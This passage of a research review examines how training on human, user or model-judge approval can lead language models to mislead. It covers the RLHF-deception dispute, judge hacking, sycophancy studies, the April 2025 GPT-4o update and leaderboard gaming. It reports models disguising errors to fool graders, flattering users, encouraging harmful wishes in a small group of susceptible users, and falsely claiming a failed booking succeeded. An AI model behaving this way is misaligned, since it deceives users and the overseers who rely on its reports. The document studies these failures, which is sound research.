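On the reading task, neither reward model had access to the passage when scoring an answer. Both received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as insufficient.

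A model that can't find the answer can only guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, so the main thing training could improve was its argument.

They then fixed one of the three settings, which used a general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. Llama 2 couldn't handle such long texts, so they used the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions to resemble those in earlier experiments on debate. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%.

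When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to stop the decline. The large gain in accuracy depended on access to the passage.

In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they don't know whether people would have judged the repaired model's answers more accurately. They also didn't retrain the models in the other two settings. On the programming task, they found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result.

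In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original team said the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. They said that withholding the passage was meant to simulate a person who doesn't have time to check a long article, and that popular training software often shortens texts. They described the study as a "model organism", the field's term for a system that researchers build with a known fault to study it. They maintained that the deception of people was unintended, since they had never asked for or explicitly rewarded it.

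The critics answered that the paper hadn't mentioned the missing passages and had presented its method as standard practice. The earlier debate experiments that the original team cited had also withheld the text from judges but gave them other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A reader who commented on the critique's original post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, made a similar objection, noting that later papers had cited the study as a natural example of the problem.

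Nobody in this dispute denies that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, even with the full passage in front of them. The critique is about the cause. The reward model didn't have the article, so it couldn't check any claims against it, whereas a person with three minutes could check a few. The reading experiments therefore show what happens when the reward barely depends on whether an answer is true. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming result is stronger evidence, because the reward came from running each program and most of the problem descriptions were complete.

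### More right answers and more wrong ones

The repaired experiment shows that a reward model fitted to human preferences can make a language model more accurate. Evidence from successive commercial models also supports this, with a complication. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and two other families, LLaMA and BLOOM. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting a document.

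The models trained to follow instructions, often with human feedback, gave more correct answers than the raw models, but also more wrong ones. The raw models often gave no real answer, whereas the instruction-trained models nearly always gave a plausible reply.

In a hypothetical example, a raw model gets 20 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and fails to answer 60. After training, it gets 50 right, gets 45 wrong and fails to answer 5. Both its accuracy and the number of wrong answers its users need to catch have more than doubled.

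Zhou and colleagues also asked people, most of them not experts, to judge whether answers were correct. The participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy sums and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. They often accepted wrong answers to other questions, even ones they recognised as difficult.

Human approval can't fully explain the extra wrong answers. Developers have tended to penalise hedging in training, and raters in some datasets mark down uncertain answers, which would push models to answer when they should decline. But the BLOOM models showed a similar pattern, even though their developers trained them on a range of written tasks without human ratings. Learning to answer every question in the expected form may be enough to make models give wrong answers where they would otherwise have given none.

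*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied misleading language instead of wrong answers. After RLHF, the share of responses with the evaluator's top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions about politics, the use of weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, rose by 4.1%. Ratings and misleading language can therefore rise together, but these figures don't measure whether the models also got more facts right.

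### What the evaluator is able to check

Disguising errors raises a prover's approval rate more on hard problems, where it makes more errors. Suppose a grader approves every correct proof and misses half of the wrong ones. If the prover gets 20% of its proofs right on hard problems, its approval rate is 60%. Getting 30% right would raise that to 65%. If it still got 20% right but disguised its errors well enough for the grader to miss 60% of them, its approval rate would rise to 68%. On easy problems, where the prover gets 90% right, the same improvement in disguise would add only one point.

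A model gains more approval from improving its accuracy when the grader catches more errors. If the grader misses only 10% of wrong proofs, going from 20% to 30% correct raises approval by nine percentage points, compared with five if the grader misses half. Disguising errors could still raise approval, but it is harder when the grader has more knowledge, more time or a solution to compare the proof with.

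In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, which few people can read in that time. The experiment didn't vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it can't show how much more time or greater skill would have helped.

People short of time tend to skim. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators of fluent answers had trouble spotting contradictions and often filled in gaps themselves. They looked for familiar terms, such as the names of countries or institutions, and could take these as signs that an answer was about the right events even when the connections between them were wrong.

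Experts can work under much better conditions. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs by AI systems, gave its judges a reference solution where one existed and required a written reason for each verdict. Only judges qualified to assess undergraduate problems graded them. The judges marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. That figure measures their confidence, not their accuracy, and the experts who graded proofs for *IMProofBench* often disagreed about whether the logic was faulty.

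Reference material seems to help most with the kind of proof that would mislead the grader in the running example. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) tested language models as graders. Without reference material, a model gave weak proofs (those that deserved 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too many. The researchers then read the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements in score, and in 80% of them a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error.

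A reference solution gives the grader something outside the proof to check it against, as the white lines did for the people judging the gripper and the full passage did for the repaired reward model. The reference doesn't need to be a complete ground truth, since a correct proof may take a different route.

### Experiments on newer models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models. For some of these conversations, the researchers made persuasion itself the reward by training a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated most persuasive.

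With open models, selecting for convincing replies raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The persuasive gain with commercial models was only about 0.63 points. Participants reported their opinions on an issue and didn't grade the replies, so the experiment doesn't measure approval. But it shows that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy even when nobody rewards falsehood.

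The selected replies contained more factual claims, and people found conversations with more claims more convincing. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. The inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of including many claims than a cause of the persuasion. A prover could lose accuracy in a similar way if its grader preferred proofs that cited many theorems, because each extra citation is another chance to cite a theorem wrongly.

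Developers now often use language models as judges in training, and several experiments from 2026 test the effects. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems, with rewards based on either a model's judgment or the true answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 percentage points in accuracy with rewards based on the true answers, but made no clear gain with a judge. The stronger judge accepted one answer with fluent working whose last line gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

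An even smaller model didn't improve measurably with either reward, so the judge doesn't explain that failure. Exploitation and learning also overlapped. In 33 of 42 runs, the researchers' sign that judge hacking had begun appeared before the accuracy of answers sampled in training peaked. A developer who stopped training at that sign would often have stopped while the model was still getting better at the task.

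*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with judges that reasoned for different lengths of time before giving a verdict. Models trained with the judge that reasoned less reached high scores from that judge sooner but exploited it more, according to a stronger judge. The judge that reasoned more produced better models. The stronger judge was also a language model, so any weakness it shared with the training judges would have gone unnoticed.

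A plausible explanation can also lead judges to accept wrong answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge text and images together. They rejected wrong answers 12 to 14 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. The judges had called some answers "definitely incorrect" when they saw no explanation. They accepted 36% to 39% of these after seeing a plausible one, but only 10% when the explanation gave no support for the answer. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than ordinary ones, so a model that only learns to justify its answers clearly could mislead judges just as much.

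### Has the gap narrowed?

In mathematics with known answers and in much of programming, developers have largely avoided the problem by replacing human verdicts on individual answers with automatic checks, which compare an answer with the known one or run a program against tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift. A model can still exploit gaps in the tests, as happened with the programs that passed the two easiest ones.

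Creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks by AI agents have no such check. For these, developers still rely on people, or on models that stand in for them, and Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as the work gets longer. Stronger models make fewer mistakes on the tasks researchers used in 2024, so there are fewer errors to disguise. But people now give them harder work, and on tasks near the limit of an expert's ability, the expert may need a model's help to find the errors.

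It isn't clear whether the gap has narrowed for work of this kind. The 2026 experiment with longer and shorter reasoning suggests that a better judge reduces it, but all three experiments from that year used models as judges, not people. The experiments don't show how often a person with ten minutes would accept a wrong answer from a current model, or whether that person would have caught the same error before the model was trained.

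## What happens when the users themselves supply the reward?

The freelancers and students who judged answers for Wen and colleagues earned more for accurate judgments, and it made no difference to them which answer was right. Users are rarely neutral. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to quit a job, or whether a proof they spent a week on is sound, usually hopes for a particular answer. If the developer rewards replies that users like, a model can earn reward by giving them that answer.

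Developers have practical reasons to train on users' reactions anyway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a thumbs-up costs the developer nothing and that satisfied users are good for business. They also explain that users are easier to exploit than hired raters because a user's messages can reveal what that person believes or wants, and the same person then judges the reply. A model usually has no information about which hired rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average.

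Suppose the prover becomes a public service that checks proofs people send in, and half of those proofs contain a mistake. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of replies that accept their proof and to 40% of replies that point out a gap. A service that always judges correctly gets a thumbs-up 65% of the time, while one that accepts every proof without checking it gets 90%. A few users, such as a student who still has a day to fix a proof, would rather hear about a gap, and they may write "please be harsh". A model that notices such remarks can criticise those users' proofs, accept everyone else's and get a thumbs-up even more often.

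### Agreement in the chatbots of 2023

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear or already believe, at the cost of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using four tests:

- They asked for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, with or without a remark such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this". The assistants praised the same text more when the user liked it or had written it, and less when the user disliked it.
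- After an assistant answered a question, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions, and assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.
- The user mentioned a wrong answer as a guess while asking the question. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
- The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

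An assistant should sometimes defer to a user who objects, since the user may know something it doesn't. In the second test, however, the user offered no reason or evidence.

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether human preferences had rewarded this behaviour. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered with the others held equal:

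P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a feature's weight, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user consistently had one of the largest effects, but truthfulness also helped. The annotators had chatted with the models, which makes them more like users than most hired raters. Even so, their choices show a mild preference for agreement, much weaker than Claude 1.3's behaviour would suggest.

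A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers compared a sycophantic reply that persuasively agreed with the misconception and a reply that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. They did not hold the misconception and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, though on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure probably reflects more than a bias toward agreement, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply from 4,096 drafts and compared it with a bare statement of fact.

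Using this preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but using it for reinforcement learning increased the tendency to tailor feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 13 saved versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version that had gone through later training did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so they weren't simply yielding where they were unsure. Later training includes imitating example conversations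 as well as learning from preferences, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the reward was responsible.

### What agreement does to the person who gets it

When a user asks a model for advice about a quarrel with a friend, there is no reference answer to check the advice against, and the friend isn't there to object. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They define "social sycophancy" as excessive approval of a person's actions or self-image, which can occur even when a model contradicts what the person said. For example, a model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" is disagreeing with the person while approving of what they did.

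They first compared 11 models with people. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When given descriptions of harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

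Next, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return with similar questions. In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply, and the effects on their judgment were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

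Participants who believed that a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who knew it came from an AI system, but it changed both groups' views of the conflict by about the same amount. Participants often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery. This distinction hardly matters for a model in training, since the endorsing reply gets more reward either way. The timing of the ratings matters more, because participants gave them right after the conversation, when they felt vindicated. A rating given then would not reflect later harm, such as a friendship that stays broken because the user never apologized.

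Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not what they did later, and they did not train any model on the ratings. The experiments by Williams and colleagues show what such training could produce, although the users were simulated.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and marked each conversation good or bad. After each round of training on these marks, the updated model held new conversations. The researchers wrote situations of four kinds in which they expected users to reward the wrong thing.

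| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
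| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The booking case resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides its error messages, because in both cases the user can't see that the system has failed. In the third situation, the model earned its reward by changing what the user did, which then changed how the user rated the rest of the conversation. That is closer to tampering with the evaluator than to exploiting existing tastes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this situation was unrealistic.

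It is not very surprising that a model trained by users who reward harm learns to do harm, so the more important experiment used mostly sensible users. In the therapy conversations, as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model could identify them from short descriptions of users' backgrounds, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

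A calculation with invented numbers shows why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users approve 80% of responsible replies and 30% of indulgent ones, while susceptible users approve 30% of responsible replies and 90% of indulgent ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is always responsible gets 79.0% approval and one that is always indulgent gets 31.2%. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it prefers gets 80.2%. Ordinary users never see the indulgent replies, so their objections to them don't lower the model's approval.

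The same selectivity makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 random conversations will find two susceptible users on average and has a 13% chance of finding none. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, their harmful models often scored no worse than the original. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores did not differ.

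They also tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But it did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The other safeguard was a second language model that read each conversation and removed the harmful ones from training. Of the several versions tested, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale of harm, none was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned instead to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. In the therapy and political conversations,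 the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful wish by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that such text may not reflect how the model reaches its decisions. Either way, someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions would often have found expressed concern for the user.

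Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But no real person took part, and the researchers chose both how the susceptible users behaved and which clues identified them. The results show that training can find a small group of exploitable users if the group exists and the model can recognise it, but not how large such a group is among the users of a real product.

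### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

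In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), a longer account, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

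A reward can change direction in this way even if nobody alters the main signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

- honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favours the honest reply as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, although the main signal still rewards honesty over flattery as strongly as before.

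OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the real weights or the separate effect of each change. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are therefore a likely cause, but nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

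The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results looked good on automatic tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged their response by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. The new reward came partly from the same kind of evidence, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well in this trial.

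The only useful warning came from staff who test models by talking to them at length. Some felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when trials with users went well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. In its first account, the company had promised to base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities.

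Rewarding long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually discover the harm, as they would when they arrive at an airport without a ticket. It would help less with the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who came away more convinced that they were right and more eager to return. Letting users choose the assistant's personality has a different drawback. Someone who asks for a warm and encouraging assistant wants encouragement, but they probably haven't asked it to approve a faulty proof.

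### Votes on a public leaderboard

Users also influence models through public rankings. Visitors to LMArena type a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so voters can't favour a company they like. But a voter may have an opinion about the answer, and their question can give the model clues to it, as any other user's can. A high ranking is good publicity, so companies have a reason to tune their models for votes.

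When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that placed the model second on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta had earned the score with an experimental version adapted for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis, and had released a different version for download. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked about thirty places lower. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of chattiness alone.

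Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one company. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, they found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed voters closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed models, so their developers got more data on what voters liked. In one experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions, as judged by another language model.

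The operators replied that any developer could test models privately and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They disputed several of the figures, including the share of open models. They also argued that private testing helps developers learn what people prefer, and that new votes after release correct a score that was high by luck.

The last argument holds for luck but not for flattery. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance typically moves each measured score about 10 points up or down. The highest scorer will look about 20 points better than it is, and new votes will gradually remove this advantage. But if a variant scored highest because it flatters voters, new voters will like it for the same reason. More votes would then confirm its score without showing whether it gives better answers.

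*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That seems too strong, since people can often tell whether an answer helped them, especially when they can try it out. Singh and colleagues were more sympathetic, suggesting that some of the faults had built up gradually as an academic project came under pressure from large companies. They believed the operators could restore trust in it through reasonable changes, such as limiting private testing and stopping companies from withdrawing scores.

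The operators had already tried to correct for style. Their ranking gives each model a strength, *s*, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. In August 2024 they added terms for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ × (style_A − style_B)

Here "style" means the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, each with its own γ. The calculation can separate style from strength because the same model writes some answers more elaborately than others. For example, if two models are equally strong but one model's style adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning, that model wins about 60% of votes. The original method would have attributed this advantage to strength, while the corrected one attributes it to style. After the correction, some small models with elaborate answers, such as GPT-4o mini,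 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The operators later made the corrected ranking the default.

The correction can take away credit that a longer answer earned by being more informative. It also leaves in place the effect of anything that nobody has counted. Headings are easy to count, but measuring whether an answer flattered the voter would require knowing what the voter believed.

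### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Evidence on whether newer models are less sycophantic is mixed. According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* (2026), two Stanford researchers tested 20 language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 well-known quirks drawn from earlier papers. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared in the newer models, but three had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

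Comparisons of particular models can look more encouraging. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues ran long simulated conversations with two OpenAI models and scored how strongly each praised or flattered the user. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and its successor GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

Klem and Peters tested four newer models on posts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used. They looked for four kinds of social sycophancy: validating the writer's feelings or behaviour, softening criticism, accepting the writer's description of the situation, and clearing whichever side of a conflict was asking of blame. They gave each model the same posts through both the public app and the developer interface, which most researchers use. The table combines the four measures.

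| Model | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the developer interface. Companies often give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, which might explain the difference, but the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. The result suggests that published tests often understate the sycophancy the public encounters, since 96% of the 113 studies in an earlier review relied mainly on the developer interface.

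These percentages are not error rates, because validation and gentle criticism can be kind and appropriate, and another language model judged whether each reply showed them. The behavior in the fourth measure is harder to excuse, because a model that clears both sides of a conflict is giving a verdict that depends on who is asking. Klem and Peters described the same conflict from each side and counted how often a model told both people that they were not at fault. DeepSeek's model cleared both people in 82.3% of conflicts through the developer interface and 43.0% in the app.

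The four models were also not the strongest available in November 2026, so the results may not hold for stronger ones. Which models rank worst also depends on the test. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of agreement with factual claims and the least on a test of social sycophancy, although both tests covered the same models. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy in the research they reviewed, and found that none of this work had tested whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

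## Does a proof checker take the human evaluator out of theorem proving?

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal system, so a prover trained against it gains nothing by being agreeable or fluent. But people still choose the theorems, translate them into formal language, decide whether a shorter proof is better, and judge which results matter. Several of these choices affect the prover's reward.

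### Training against Lean

A Lean file states a theorem, for instance that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers n and m, and then gives a series of instructions called tactics. One tactic might rewrite the goal with a known lemma, and another might simplify it. Lean runs the tactics in order and reports an error if one fails or if part of the theorem is still unproved at the end. A small program within Lean, called the kernel, then checks the complete proof.

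To train a prover, a developer has a language model write a proof of a formal statement, usually many times. Lean checks each attempt, which gets a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026) attributes much of the recent progress in formal theorem proving to this method.

The invented grader's approval rate depended on elegance as well as correctness. With Lean as the grader, the approval rate is the share of proofs that are correct, because Lean rejects any proof with a gap and gives no extra credit for elegance.

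When Lean checks a proof, the prover can't exploit evaluator tendencies that depend on somebody reading it, such as a liking for brevity, trust in a confident tone or a tidy layout, reluctance to disappoint the author, and tiredness. If the proof cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean returns an error message.

Tiredness matters when people check long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof ran to some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that the referees worked on it for years and ended up "99% certain". Hales and his collaborators finished a machine-checked version in 2014.

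With a proof checker, the author's reputation also stops mattering. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a proof of a well-known open problem about magic squares. The reviewer didn't look for a mistake, reasoning that such proofs nearly always contain one and that it would be hard to find, but advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. He did so with the help of AI coding agents, and found that his manuscript had left a claim unproved. The reviewer was right about the proof, but had judged it by how often such proofs are wrong, and would presumably have responded the same way to a sound proof from the same author.

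Lean can have faults of its own. It compiles a file that contains the word "sorry" in place of a proof, giving only a warning, so a developer has to reject such files and check which axioms each proof relies on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions a recent soundness bug, an error that could let Lean accept a proof of something false. A prover that used such a bug would be exploiting software, like the simulated robot that slid along the ground, rather than a human evaluator's preferences. Running the proof through independently written checkers makes such an exploit much less likely to succeed.

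The check can also be hard to repeat. Anthropic's Claude produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 that was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when compiling it. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores.

A larger problem for training is that Lean gives no partial credit, so a proof that fails at the last step gets the same zero reward as nonsense. A prover that succeeds at a theorem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 6% chance of earning any reward in 64 attempts. Developers can respond by starting with easier problems or by adding a grader that rewards progress, but either choice can bring human judgment back into training.

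### People still set the problems

A proof checker takes over only the grading, so a human evaluator still affects the average reward by choosing the problems.

If a teacher alternates provable and unprovable statements and asks only for a verdict, a learner can get full marks by using each statement's position, as before. If the learner has to supply a checkable proof or counterexample, the pattern alone earns no marks, though it still indicates which of the two to look for. The prover that tries the previous problem's method first would also keep its advantage under Lean. It would solve more problems within a time limit for as long as the problems stayed in their habitual order, and Lean would accept its proofs because they would be valid, regardless of why the prover tried that method.

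The selection of problems still matters when their order is irrelevant. MiniF2F, a popular test for formal provers, has 488 competition-level problems, mostly in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Competition setters look for problems with neat solutions that a student can find in an hour or two. A prover can become very good at these without becoming much better at research, where problems may not have neat solutions.

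### When shorter proofs earn more

An older experiment shows how a reward can favour unwanted proofs even when every proof is correct. In *Towards Finding Longer Proofs*, Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues (2019) trained a prover called FLoP on Robinson arithmetic, a theory of addition and multiplication with very few axioms. Its proofs are simple but extremely long. For example, proving that ((8 + 5) · 8) · 5 = 520 takes over 16,000 steps.

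FLoP was trained with a curriculum. Once it had a proof of a training problem, it practised from near the end of that proof, and the starting point moved earlier as its success rate rose. Whenever it found a shorter proof, it replaced the stored one. On problems of medium difficulty, the curriculum raised its success rate from 46% to 75%. For the hardest set, it trained on 810 equations built from 0 and 1 and was then tested on equations with numbers from 2 to 9. On that set, the curriculum cut its success rate from 47% to 3%.

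Zombori and colleagues traced this to a bias in the reward towards shorter proofs. They give the example

(1 + 1) + (2 · 2) = (0 + 2) + 4

One way to prove it is to work out both sides and show that each equals 6. Another is to notice that 1 + 1 = 0 + 2 and that 2 · 2 = 4. The second proof is shorter, but it works only when parts of the two sides match, which they don't in ((3 + 4) · 2) + 6 = ((1 + 1) · 5) · 2. Working out both sides always succeeds. After reading FLoP's proofs, Zombori and colleagues concluded that FLoP was better at discovering these shortcuts when trained with the curriculum, and therefore learned them more thoroughly.

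The choice of training material also made a large difference. FLoP solved 37% of the test problems after training on just one problem from the hardest category and its proof, although this figure comes from a single run.

A bias toward short proofs can arise even if no evaluator prefers them, because many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.37 at the start of a 100-step proof and 0.13 at the start of a 200-step proof. The bias did harm when a proof was short because of a coincidence in the training problem, but it was not harmful everywhere. FLoP and an earlier prover both solved 351 of the hardest test problems, and FLoP's proof was shorter in 298 of those cases.

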